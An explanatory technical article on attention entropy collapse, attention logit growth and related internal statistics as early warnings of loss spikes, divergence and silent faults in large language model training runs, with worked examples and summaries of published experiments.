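# Attention entropy collapse and other internal statistics as early warnings in large training runs

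## How large training runs fail and what is measured while they run

Engineers who train large language models record numbers about the model's internals during training, because some of these numbers change before the training visibly fails. One is attention entropy, which measures how evenly a model's attention is spread across the words of its input. In some unstable runs it drops almost to zero, which researchers call attention entropy collapse. Engineers also record the size of the attention scores, the shape of the weight updates and the curvature of the loss. A whole-model statistic is any such number computed during training from weights, activations (the intermediate values inside the network), gradients or losses, without testing the model for a particular behaviour.

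### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, usually the longest stage of its development, a program adjusts the weights to make the function better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six openly released models. The largest was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in 450,000 steps.

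Each step starts with a batch, a sample of text. For that largest model, a batch held 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 34 million tokens. At every position, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over the batch. A loss of 0.9, roughly this model's loss after 210,000 steps, corresponds to a typical probability of about 40 percent for the right token.

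The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed a little. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to move the weights in a direction that should lower the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. If the learning rate is too high, the updates overshoot and the loss rises. Networks are especially fragile at the start, so most runs begin with a warmup, during which the learning rate climbs from almost nothing to its peak. The K2 Team started at one ten-thousandth of the peak and reached it after 4,500 steps. The team also clipped gradients, shrinking any whose overall length exceeded 1.0. About every 250 steps, it saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's internal state from which training can resume.

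### One attention layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers (61 in the largest *K2-Horizon* model). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. In mixture-of-experts models, the feed-forward part consists of many blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

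The attention part multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself, and divides each product by the square root of the key's dimension. This gives one attention logit per pair of tokens. The softmax function exponentiates the token's logits and divides each exponential by their sum, giving positive attention weights that add up to one. The token's output is the weighted average of the values. A layer runs this computation in many parallel units called heads, each with its own query matrix.

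Softmax is very sensitive to the scale of its logits because it exponentiates them. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the same logits are multiplied by ten, the first token receives 99.995 percent. The attention entropy is then close to zero, and small changes in the logits hardly alter the weights, so very little gradient reaches the queries and keys through the softmax.

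### Adam's running averages

The usual optimizer is Adam, most often in a variant called AdamW that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For each weight, Adam stores a running average *m* of the gradient *g* and a running average *v* of its square. Apart from a correction that matters only early on, the rule is:

- *m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*
- *v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²
- change in the weight = −(learning rate) × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

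The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. *K2-Horizon* gives β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, so the two averages cover roughly the last 10 and 20 steps.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that, because dividing by √*v* cancels the scale of the gradient, the size of an Adam update depends mainly on the learning rate, and a small gradient that keeps pointing the same way can push a parameter a long distance. The division also makes updates too large when *v* lags behind a rise in the gradient. If a steady gradient suddenly grows tenfold and stays there, then with β₂ = 0.999, a common default, the update twenty steps later is about five times its normal size, because *m* has caught up and *v* has not. With β₂ = 0.95, it is only about a tenth larger than normal. *COPUS* (2026) traces some loss spikes to this lag. When the batch size increases mid-run, the learning rate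 rises with it while *v* still reflects the old gradients, and for a few steps the updates are too large for stable training.

### Divergence, spikes and silent faults

Divergence is a rise in the training loss from which the run does not recover. It can take a long time to build up. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied runs that failed permanently after training for a long time. They call these failures "time-bomb spikes" and found that rounding error in the model's final layer grew rapidly beforehand.

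Donaghy and colleagues caught a slow fault at an earlier stage. The gradient norm of their 1.6-billion-parameter model began to rise gradually after about 116 billion tokens because the low-precision code for the backward pass of attention returned zero gradients for the queries. A learned scaling factor on the queries and keys grew steadily to compensate, and the team saw attention entropy collapse as a result. They fixed the code and removed the scaling factor.

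A loss spike is a sharp jump in the loss, which often recovers, sometimes within a few steps. Many spikes do no lasting harm. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model of text and biological sequences, compares checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and finds essentially the same held-out loss. A spike's width seems to matter more than its height. The K2 Team's earlier report, *K2-V2* (2025), separates narrow spikes, which the team left alone, from wide ones, which sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tasks.

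A training run can need intervention even if its loss recovers quickly from spikes. When Marin, an open model-building project, shared a spiky loss curve from its 32-billion-parameter run, many of the people its engineers talked to thought spikes with a fast recovery were fine. But the run had an unstable stretch around steps 70,000 to 80,000, which Marin resolved by switching mid-run to an architecture with QK normalization. This method bounds the attention logits by rescaling queries and keys before their dot product.

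Silent faults are harder to catch because the loss looks normal. Some come from processors that return wrong results without raising an error, which Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) examined in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. Some of the resulting corruption behaves like harmless numerical noise, and some leads to spikes, divergence or stalled progress. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the loss on faulty machines stayed close to normal while the weights drifted from those that healthy machines produced.

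Software can do the same. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) mentions a subtle bug in tensor parallelism, the splitting of weight matrices across processors. According to a summary, *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the processors that shared a matrix all started from the same random seed when each needed its own. The team noticed only after training on a trillion tokens, when the 3-billion-parameter model was performing worse than expected, and had to restart the run from the beginning.

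A silent fault can later show up in the loss. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately truncated numbers in the backward pass of attention. At step 15,000, the recent weight updates already had an abnormal shape, although the loss was still falling and accuracy on a standard benchmark was still improving. The loss began to rise near step 19,000.

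### Restarts, rollbacks and their cost

When a run fails, engineers resume it from a checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* calls this a restart if they use the latest checkpoint and a rollback if they use an earlier one. For its largest model, a monitor checked the recent losses every half hour. If ten consecutive steps all had losses above 0.97, with at least one above 1.2, the monitor automatically relaunched the run from the last checkpoint before those steps. Such thresholds are specific to one run and its current level of loss, so engineers have to reset them when that level shifts.

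Rolling back the run does not remove the cause, so engineers often change something too. *COPUS* describes two well-known cases. Google's team restarted its PaLM model from about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the batches that had triggered it. Meta's team lowered the learning rate before restarting its OPT model, according to the model's logs.

The same loss spike can return after a rollback. Near step 199,555, the loss of the largest *K2-Horizon* model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Six attempts to resume from step 199,500 reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there again. A rollback to step 196,000 got the run past that point, but trouble returned about a thousand steps later, and the run resumed more than forty times from a single checkpoint before a deeper rollback worked. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rollbacks also restored training of trillion-parameter models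 for a while before the spikes recurred. The spikes consistently accompanied extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the developers had to change how those layers worked.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, estimate that developing their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The pretraining part includes resumptions after crashes. At the same price, a lost day on that cluster costs about $49,000. The longest rollback of the largest *K2-Horizon* model discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training.

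### What engineers log

Large training runs routinely track the loss, the gradient norm (the length of the gradient taken as one long vector) and the parameter norm (the same for the weights), as *K2-V2* does. These take almost no extra computation, since training already produces the loss and the gradient, and clipping requires the gradient's length. A training program can also respond to them automatically. Donaghy and colleagues set theirs to skip five updates whenever the gradient norm exceeded 5, which happened twice in 80,957 steps.

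Attention entropy and the largest attention logit are harder to measure because FlashAttention, the prevalent implementation of attention, never stores the full table of logits. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, each head's table has 8,192 × 8,192 possible entries, about 67 million. Writing it to a processor's main memory and reading it back would take longer than much of the arithmetic. FlashAttention therefore combines the operations into one program, or kernel, that works through the table block by block in the small, fast memory on the chip. It keeps only the running totals that the softmax needs and discards each block after use. Huang and colleagues note that to read the largest logit, engineers must either modify the kernel or compute the logits a second time, and they consider both unacceptable in a large run. This judgment is somewhat strong, since they also report that frontier developers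 use these statistics. A compromise that takes less computation is to calculate them occasionally on a probe set, a small fixed collection of examples.

Curvature takes even more computation to measure. The usual measure, sharpness, is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, this table would have a billion billion entries, so researchers estimate the eigenvalue from repeated extra passes through the network.

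### What a statistic can show

When a logged statistic changes around the time of a failure, the change may support any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim about a warning statistic is that it moves together with the failure. In *K2-V2*, jumps in the gradient norm cluster in the same part of training as loss spikes. This association doesn't give anyone time to act before a spike.

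A stronger claim is that the statistic moves earlier. The updates that Huang and colleagues monitored moved about 4,000 steps earlier, but the researchers had planted the fault and had a healthy run for comparison. An engineer with a single live run has no known fault to look for and no healthy run to compare it with, and also needs to know how often the same alarm goes off when nothing is wrong.

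The third claim is that the statistic is part of what causes the failure, which takes an intervention to show. Chen and colleagues varied the numerical precision of their runs. Lower precision made the time-bomb spikes come earlier and higher precision made training more stable, which is good evidence that rounding error helps cause the spikes. Showing that a statistic is causal doesn't establish that it is a useful warning, since it may change too late, and a statistic can be a useful warning without being causal.

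The failures described so far are all broken runs, but a model can also change while its loss looks healthy. During a later training stage of the 3.7-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon* model, scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell by about 28 percentage points and scores on school mathematics by about 15, with no spike in the loss. Both had recovered by the next checkpoint that the team tested, so the dip might reflect how the model formatted its answers more than a loss of ability. Developers would most want early notice of a safety-relevant change, meaning a change in a model's dangerous abilities, aims or honesty, and such a change could happen in a run that is going well by every ordinary measure. A further question is therefore whether the statistics that give early warning of a broken run could also show that a model is becoming dangerous during a healthy one.

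## Attention entropy and its collapse

Attention entropy condenses one token's attention weights into a single number. If token *i* gives weight Aᵢⱼ to token *j*, the entropy of its row of weights is

- Ent(Aᵢ) = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The entropy ranges from zero, when one token receives all the weight, to the logarithm of the number of tokens, when all of them receive equal weight. Exponentiating the entropy makes it easier to interpret. A row with an entropy of 3 nats is as spread out as equal attention to about 20 tokens, because e³ ≈ 20.

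Each head in each layer produces one such row per token, so engineers log averages. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) named the collapse in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* and averaged entropy over token positions, heads and examples. In a language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token always has zero entropy. Perfectly even attention over 1,024 tokens therefore averages about 5.94 nats, although the last token's row reaches 6.93. Some researchers divide the entropy by its maximum to get a scale from 0 to 1.

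Averaging over heads can also hide a local failure. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, one head that falls from 5 nats to zero lowers the overall mean by only 0.035 nats. Logging each layer separately is also useful because, in the deepest translation models that Zhai and colleagues trained, the collapse could occur in the first layers, the last layers or both.

### A worked example

In a row of 1,024 attention logits where 1,023 are equal and one is higher by *g*, the token with the higher logit receives a weight of e^g / (e^g + 1,023).

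| Gap *g* | Weight on the favoured token | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.93 |
| 5 | 12.7% | 6.43 |
| 10 | 95.6% | 0.49 |
| 15 | 99.97% | 0.005 |

Widening the gap from 0 to 5 lowers the entropy by half a nat, and widening it from 5 to 10 lowers it by almost six more. At a gap of 6.93, the favoured token has half of all the weight, but the entropy is still 4.16. If the gap widened steadily during training, an engineer watching entropy would see little change for a long time and then a sudden fall.

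Sharp attention always needs a wide range of logits. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Less Is More*, prove that if one of *N* tokens receives a weight of at least 1 − ε, then

- largest logit − smallest logit ≥ log[(*N* − 1)(1 − ε) / ε]

The other *N* − 1 tokens share at most ε of the attention weight, so at least one of them gets ε/(*N* − 1) or less. The ratio of two softmax weights is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so taking the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest weights gives the result. For 1,024 tokens and a weight of 95 percent on one of them, the logit range must be at least 9.9.

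A large logit range makes collapse possible but does not show that it has happened. If half of the 1,024 logits equal 20 and the other half equal 0, the attention still spreads evenly over 512 tokens, and the entropy is 6.24.

### Collapse in unstable runs

Zhai and colleagues at Apple first studied a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats them as tokens. In a well-tuned run on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, early oscillations of the loss coincided with sharp dips in attention entropy. When the team doubled the learning rate, entropy fell to near zero throughout the model and training diverged. They then tried eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup, and training diverged with all but the default settings.

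Entropy collapse and training failure also occurred together in other kinds of model. A 36-layer speech recognizer trained well at a learning rate of 0.5, but at 1.0 its attention entropy collapsed and its loss grew. The translation experiments are more informative because runs of the same model differed only in the random seed. With 18 encoder and 18 decoder layers, one run in three diverged, and its attention entropy collapsed. With 100 layers of each and DeepNorm, a method for stabilizing very deep models, two runs in three diverged, again with entropy collapse.

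Entropy collapse and training instability did not always occur together. A translation model with 50 layers on each side went through a small collapse, recovered and converged, so an alarm triggered by the collapse would have been false. In self-supervised image training, where the model learns without labels, Zhai and colleagues found a second kind of instability that began with large gradients in the early layers, and a fix for those gradients did not prevent entropy collapse. A 32-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text showed neither instability nor collapse. They suggested that restricting attention to earlier tokens makes collapse less likely. The restriction doesn't rule collapse out, since Donaghy and colleagues later saw it in a language model with a faulty attention kernel.

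Zhai and colleagues write that collapse and instability "appear in tandem", but they did not measure how many steps separated a fall in entropy from the rise in loss, so their experiments don't show how much warning, if any, a fall in entropy gives.

### How low entropy can go

Zhai and colleagues also proved a lower bound on entropy. Let *X* hold the token vectors entering an attention layer, and let σ be the spectral norm of the query–key product, W_K W_Qᵀ, multiplied by the spectral norm of XXᵀ. For *T* tokens, with β = exp(−σ√(T/(T − 1))), every row satisfies

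- Ent(Aᵢ) ≥ log(1 + (T − 1)β) + σ√(T(T − 1)) β / (1 + (T − 1)β)

When σ and *T* are large, this floor behaves like Tσe^(−σ), so it falls exponentially as the weights grow. The proof shows that, among rows of logits with the same norm, entropy is lowest when one logit is high and all the others are equal, as in the worked example. The table above therefore also gives the floor for 1,024 tokens, with σ almost equal to the gap. The floor is about 6.43 nats at σ = 5 and 0.49 at σ = 10.

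A row's entropy can stay far above its lower bound, which is very low in practice. Suppose layer normalization has given unit variance to 1,024 token vectors with 768 entries each. The spectral norm of XXᵀ is then at least 1,024, so σ is large unless the query–key product is tiny. The theorem explains why growing weights make collapse possible, but an engineer could not use it to predict when a particular run will collapse.

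### The temperature experiment

Zhai and colleagues tested for a causal link by forcing entropy down in an otherwise stable training run of a vision transformer. They divided every attention logit by a temperature, normally 1. At the start of a chosen epoch (one pass through the training images), they cut the temperature to 0.1, which made all the logits ten times larger.

A cut at epoch 10, during learning-rate warmup, reduced entropy in the first attention layer to nearly zero. Sharpness rose above the threshold at which the optimizer's steps should start to diverge, and training became unstable. A cut at epoch 50 lowered entropy less, and sharpness stayed below the threshold. The model recovered, but its final accuracy was lower than that of an undisturbed run.

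At epoch 10, cutting the temperature below about 0.15 caused the collapse and pushed sharpness over the threshold, while milder cuts produced a dip from which the model recovered. The team also raised the temperature to 100 to check whether any sudden shock would have the same effect. Entropy rose and accuracy fell, but the model again recovered.

These results are good evidence that a sudden increase in the scale of the logits can destabilize training. They are weaker evidence about entropy's role, because cutting the temperature tenfold also makes every update to the query and key weights move the logits ten times as far. This effectively gives those weights a much higher learning rate, which alone might explain the instability. The control at temperature 100 doesn't rule this out, since a higher temperature makes the same updates move the logits less.

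The experiment doesn't establish the order of events either, because the team computed sharpness only at the end of each epoch, about every 310 steps, and set the timing of the entropy drop themselves. They say it is unclear whether entropy collapse and instability are causally related.

### σReparam

Zhai and colleagues' remedy, σReparam, controls the spectral norm of each weight matrix *W* through a single learned number. It works as follows:

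1. For each matrix, the program keeps two vectors of length one, *u* and *v*, which start out random.
2. At every training step, it multiplies *v* by *W* and rescales the result to length one to get a new *u*. It then multiplies *u* by the transpose of *W* and rescales again to get a new *v*. Repeating this over many steps brings the vectors close to the direction that *W* stretches most.
3. It estimates the spectral norm as σ(W) = uᵀWv.
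4. The layer then uses (γ/σ(W))·W in place of *W*, where γ is a learned number that starts at 1.

The matrix the layer uses has a spectral norm of γ. Training can raise γ, so the norm has no hard limit and the layer can still represent everything it could before. The benefit should come from how fast the norm changes. Zhai and colleagues show that, under common assumptions about gradient noise, the spectral norm of an idealized Adam update grows with the square root of the matrix's width, so the norm of a wide matrix can grow very quickly. With σReparam, the norm changes only through γ, at a rate that doesn't depend on width.

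All eight vision settings converged with σReparam and averaged 81.4 percent accuracy. The team could also drop layer normalization, warmup, weight decay and the adaptive optimizer and still reach 81.9 percent, compared with 82.1 percent for a standard recipe. The learned γ was essential for accuracy. With the spectral norm fixed at 1, training was stable but reached only 69.8 percent.

In the translation experiments, σReparam prevented divergence in ordinary models with 50 layers each in the encoder and decoder, where all three runs had diverged without it. In DeepNorm models with 100 layers, it cut divergences from two to none. Ordinary 100-layer models failed every time with or without σReparam, because their gradients vanished. σReparam was also slower, at 2,200 milliseconds per step against 1,700 for the ordinary model.

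In these runs, σReparam prevented both entropy collapse and divergence. But the team applied it to all the linear layers, so it also restrained the growth of the feed-forward and value matrices. It is therefore hard to know how much of the added stability came from its effect on entropy.

### From logit variance to large gradients

Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, trace the collapse to the way softmax responds to the variance of the logits in a row. For *N* independent, normally distributed logits with a small variance s², they show that the entropy is about

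- log *N* − (*N* − 1)s²/(2*N*)

and that it keeps falling as the variance grows. They illustrate this with 200 keys, for which the maximum entropy is 5.3 nats. For a single query, the entropy was 4.9 at a standard deviation of 1, then 3.7 at 2, 2.3 at 4 and 0.012 at 8.

ReLU kernel attention avoids the problem by using a different weighting function. It sets the negative entries of queries and keys to zero, takes their dot products and divides each by its row's total, without an exponential. Doubling a query doubles every product in its row, so the weights don't change. In the same test, the entropy of ReLU kernel attention stayed near 5.0 at every variance.

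Hong and Lee then connect low entropy to unstable gradients through the Frobenius norm of the table of attention weights, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a sequence of *N* tokens, this norm equals 1 when attention is even and √*N* when every token attends to a single token. For 768 tokens, √*N* is about 28. The norm appears in an upper bound on how strongly the layer's output responds to changes in its input, so concentrated attention allows larger gradients but doesn't guarantee them.

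Their experiments fit this account. In a one-billion-parameter language model with softmax attention, entropy fell progressively while the gradient norm rose, and the loss eventually diverged. The same model stayed stable with ReLU kernel attention and with QK normalization. In a small attention-only model, entropy dropped to zero early in training and the gradient norm exploded "at the same step".

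Entropy provided no early warning in the small model. Its gradual decline in the larger model is the best sign so far that entropy can change before the loss does, but Hong and Lee did not set an alarm threshold or check how often a stable run would cross it.

Their results are also less favorable to σReparam. They trained the small model at learning rates from 0.00001 to 10 and averaged the gap between the final loss and the best achievable loss. The average gap was 2.30 for softmax attention and 2.18 for σReparam, compared with 1.14 for QK normalization and 1.03 for ReLU kernel attention. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since Hong and Lee used plain gradient descent here and σReparam's main rationale concerns Adam. Still, limiting the norms of the weights helped only a little in this case, far less than normalizing the queries and keys themselves.

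### Raising entropy directly

A cleaner way to test whether low entropy causes training problems is to keep entropy high without changing the rest of the training recipe. *TQL* (2026) comes close to this in reinforcement learning, with transformers that estimate the future reward of an action. Larger versions of these networks performed poorly, and the researchers suspected attention collapse. They added a loss term that steers each layer's entropy toward a target, and training became stable enough for larger networks to use their extra capacity. This supports a causal role for entropy, at least in that kind of network.

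Zhu and colleagues found a much smaller effect in language models. They studied a failure in which training doesn't diverge, but the upper layers of a 270-million-parameter model concentrate their attention before the lower layers have learned stable features. When they cut the learning rate of the upper layers' queries and keys to a quarter of its usual value early in training, the final perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell from 26.80 to 26.30 on average over three runs. The model also reached the unmodified model's final loss with 13 percent fewer tokens.

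They then ran a version that kept those learning rates unchanged and penalized the model whenever the upper layers' entropy fell below 0.80, on a scale where 1 appears to mean even attention. Three percent of the way through training, the penalty had raised entropy from 0.62 to 0.80, but final perplexity improved by only 0.06. Lowering the learning rates for the queries and keys had improved it by 0.59 in the same comparison.

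The slower learning rate also raised entropy further, to 0.97, which could explain its larger gain, but another run mostly rules this out. When the researchers halved the learning rate for the queries and keys instead of quartering it, early entropy was 0.84, close to the level under the penalty, and perplexity still improved by about 0.38, roughly six times the gain from the penalty. Low entropy in this model therefore looks more like a symptom of premature learning than the main source of the harm.

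Even so, among six variants of the architecture, those with lower entropy at the three-percent mark generally gained more from the slower learning rate. Early entropy therefore gave some warning of a loss of quality that would otherwise have shown only at the end. But the pattern isn't perfectly consistent, and it rests on one comparison per architecture.

### Rank collapse, attention sinks and output entropy

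Entropy does not depend on which token receives the weight. It is zero in a layer where every token attends only to itself, and also in one where every token attends only to the first token. The Frobenius norm is √*N* in both. But in the first layer, each token's value receives a gradient from one position, while in the second, the gradients from all *N* positions add up at a single token.

*Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) similarly distinguishes two modes of entropy collapse. In "benign" collapse, the table of attention weights is nearly an identity matrix, with each token attending to itself, and the paper gives an example from a normal run whose entropy was almost zero. In "malignant" collapse, the table is low-rank, meaning that a few patterns account for nearly all of it, and training usually crashes. The singular values of the query–key product are fairly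 even in the benign case, while a few of them dominate in the malignant one. An engineer who logged these values alongside the entropy could tell the two modes apart, which isn't possible from entropy alone.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention from many others. Hong and Lee use the term as another name for entropy collapse in their introduction, but they later explain that a sink measure adds up the attention one token receives from all the others, whereas entropy describes how one token distributes its own attention. A strong sink can coexist with moderate entropy. For example, if every token gives half of its attention to the first of 1,024 tokens and spreads the rest evenly, the entropy of each token's attention is 4.16 nats.

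Sinks are common in models that work well. Sanyal, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Collapses*, report that the deeper layers of many pretrained language models have attention matrices close to rank one, and regard those layers as wasted capacity. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are useful because they help keep token representations from becoming too similar.

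*When Attention Collapses* proves that when a head attends almost entirely to one token, the updates to its query and key weights shrink toward zero. This is compatible with Hong and Lee's result, which concerns the gradient to the values. Gradients reach the queries and keys through the softmax, which is saturated, but they reach the values through the attention weights, which are at their largest. A collapsed head can therefore have almost no gradient to its queries and keys and a very large one to its values.

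In rank collapse, the vectors of different tokens become nearly the same after enough layers. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, show this in a trained GPT-2 model, where the cosine similarity between token vectors peaks at 1, the value for vectors pointing in the same direction. *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (2024) explains how rank collapse relates to entropy. Entropy collapse is a narrowing of attention onto few tokens while it mixes them, whereas rank collapse describes how uniform the tokens are after the mixing.

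The two failures can move entropy in opposite directions. In the collapsed networks of *Force without transmission* (2026), attention was almost even, with entropies of 94 to 99 percent of the maximum, compared with 65 to 69 percent in healthy networks. An alarm set only for low entropy would have missed all of these failures. According to *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025), large query and key weights at the start of training produce entropy collapse, while sufficiently strong residual connections, which carry each layer's input past it unchanged, guard against rank collapse.

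Zhai and colleagues say the attention table keeps a high rank during entropy collapse. That is true when each token attends mainly to itself, but not in an extreme sink, where every token copies the same value and the table has both low entropy and low rank. Entropy collapse and rank collapse are therefore distinct, though they can occasionally occur together.

Output entropy is calculated with the same formula, but from the model's next-token probabilities. It can rise when training fails. In the reinforcement learning runs of *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), it rose when rewards collapsed.

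### Concentrated attention in healthy models

Low attention entropy is also a normal result of learning. A head that has to find one relevant word in a long text should give most of its weight to that word. Even in Zhai and colleagues' stable vision runs with σReparam, entropy started high and fell steadily throughout training.

Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, measured attention concentration in two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo-2. They ran saved checkpoints on about 200,000 tokens of text and computed each head's attention entropy and the standard deviation of its logits. Their cutoff for concentrated attention was the average entropy of rows computed from random logits. They set the spread of those logits to the value where, in their theory, softmax starts to behave as if it were selecting a single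 entry.

In the finished 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, many heads in the later layers were below the cutoff, and some had extremely low entropy. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, which uses QK normalization, the later layers were at most slightly below the cutoff, and the most concentrated heads were in early layers. Both are ordinary, working models whose loss kept improving as training went on.

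The logits of the concentrated heads were also still growing late in training. Liu and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If the best solution is to attend to one token, larger logits always help a little, but the gradient shrinks as the weight on that token approaches 1. They predict that the spread of the logits grows with the cube root of the accumulated learning rate (the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far). The concentrated heads roughly followed this curve, although the researchers compared them with a reference line by eye and did not fit the exponent.

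An alarm that goes off whenever a head's entropy nears zero would therefore flag successful models. The speed of the fall may be more informative than the entropy level. Under the cube-root rule, the spread of a head's logits doubles only when the accumulated learning rate grows eightfold, whereas entropy in Hong and Lee's small model fell to zero early in a 10,000-step run. An engineer could compare each head's entropy with its recent values, or with the same head's entropy at the same step of a healthy run. Neither Zhai and colleagues nor Hong and Lee tested such an alarm, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

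## Growth of attention logits

Once nearly all of a token's attention rests on one other token, attention entropy has almost no room left to fall, but the logits behind this concentration can keep growing. Engineers can follow them with the maximum attention logit. For one head, this is the largest scaled dot product of a query and a key in the whole batch:

- S = max over all token pairs *i*, *j* of (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

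Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key. In a batch of 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens, one head computes more than 100 billion logits, and the statistic records only the largest, which comes from a single pair of tokens. It can therefore reveal a single head with rapidly growing logits that an average would hide, but one unusual, harmless head can also determine its value.

### Why the logits grow

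The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so attention logits could grow because queries and keys get longer or because they point in more similar directions. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that the growth came from the lengths. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) found the same in models they trained on partly random text.

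The lengths depend on the weights. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, uses a simple bound:

- |qᵢ · kⱼ| ≤ ‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖ ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖

The vectors xᵢ and xⱼ are the layer's inputs for the two tokens, and the last two terms are the spectral norms of the query and key matrices. Normalization bounds the length of the inputs, so the logits can only grow without limit if the weights do. Doubling both matrices quadruples the logits because the matrices are multiplied together, while most other activations would only double if their weights did. Wortsman and colleagues suspect that this is why attention logits become large first when weights grow.

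High learning rates encourage this growth, and so do large batches, which usually need higher learning rates. In *MERIT*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with large batches and AdamW, and the maximum logit in the first layer rose far above its level in small-batch training. LAMB, an older large-batch optimizer, reduced the logits in the first layer, but those in the twelfth layer still grew, so logging only the first layer would have missed the growth. The paper's own optimizer, which limits the largest entries of the weight matrices, also kept the logits down in the middle layers. It reached a final loss of 2.98 on the medium-sized model, compared with 3.17 for AdamW. The better loss may not be due to the smaller logits alone, because the optimizer also changes the updates to matrices that don't produce the attention logits.

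The optimizer also affects logit growth: the Kimi Team saw exploding logits more often with Muon than with AdamW. Muon, which the developers of several recent large models use for most weight matrices, takes a running average of the gradient for a whole matrix and replaces it with a matrix whose singular values are all equal, so the update is equally strong in every direction it covers. The team suggests that an Adam update concentrates on a few directions, whereas a Muon update covers so many that some are likely to coincide with directions the weights already stretch, which raises the spectral norm. They confirmed that Muon produced weights with a more even spread of singular values in an earlier 16-billion-parameter model, but they present the rest as a hypothesis.

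### Beyond the point of saturation

The worked example with 1,024 logits showed that softmax is close to saturation at a gap of about 15. Measurements on real text give a similar figure. *Photonic Exponential Approximation via Cascaded TFLN Microring Resonators toward Softmax* (2026), a paper on optical hardware, examined GPT-2's attention over passages of 128 tokens. Raising every logit more than 12 below its row's maximum to exactly 12 below changed the attention weights by less than 0.1 percent overall.

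The maximum logits that researchers associate with failed training are in the thousands. If one token's logit is 1,000 higher than those of the other 1,023 tokens, the others' combined attention weight is about 10⁻⁴³¹, which rounds to zero even in double precision. The computed entropy is then zero, and it remains zero if the gap grows to 10,000. The maximum logit rises tenfold over the same range, so it can still distinguish a mildly saturated head from one with far larger logits.

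Logit growth still matters after the attention weights have stopped changing, likely in part because long queries and keys amplify every later update. A given change in a key moves the logit in proportion to the length of the query. When logits are in the thousands, a one-percent change in some of them can be enough to switch a token's attention from one position to another.

Large logits also have larger rounding errors. If a program stores logits in the 16-bit format FP16, neighbouring representable numbers are 4 apart near 5,000, compared with 0.5 near 900. An error of 4 in a logit changes the ratio between two attention weights by a factor of about 55. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that converting the image-processing part of a self-driving car model to FP16 caused a mean error of 0.032 in its outputs when the largest query–key product was 5,125, and 0.004 in a version where it was 995.

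A large maximum logit doesn't always mean that a run is unstable. *Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon* (Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret et al., 2026) emphasizes that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 1,000 to every logit in a row therefore leaves the attention weights unchanged. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, some runs stayed stable with a maximum logit above a threshold that every diverging run had passed, so an engineer who looked only at the maximum logit might have stopped a healthy run.

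### A forecast from smaller models

Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind were the first to forecast a failed run from attention logits. They trained transformers of many sizes without QK normalization, at several learning rates. At step 2,000, they recorded the maximum logit in the first layer, which usually had the largest logits. Every run in which this maximum exceeded 10,000 diverged.

For each learning rate, they then fitted a quadratic curve to the maximum logit as a function of model size. At a learning rate of 0.01, none of the models they had trained exceeded 10,000, but the curve crossed that level at the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained a model of that size, and it diverged, with a maximum logit close to the predicted value.

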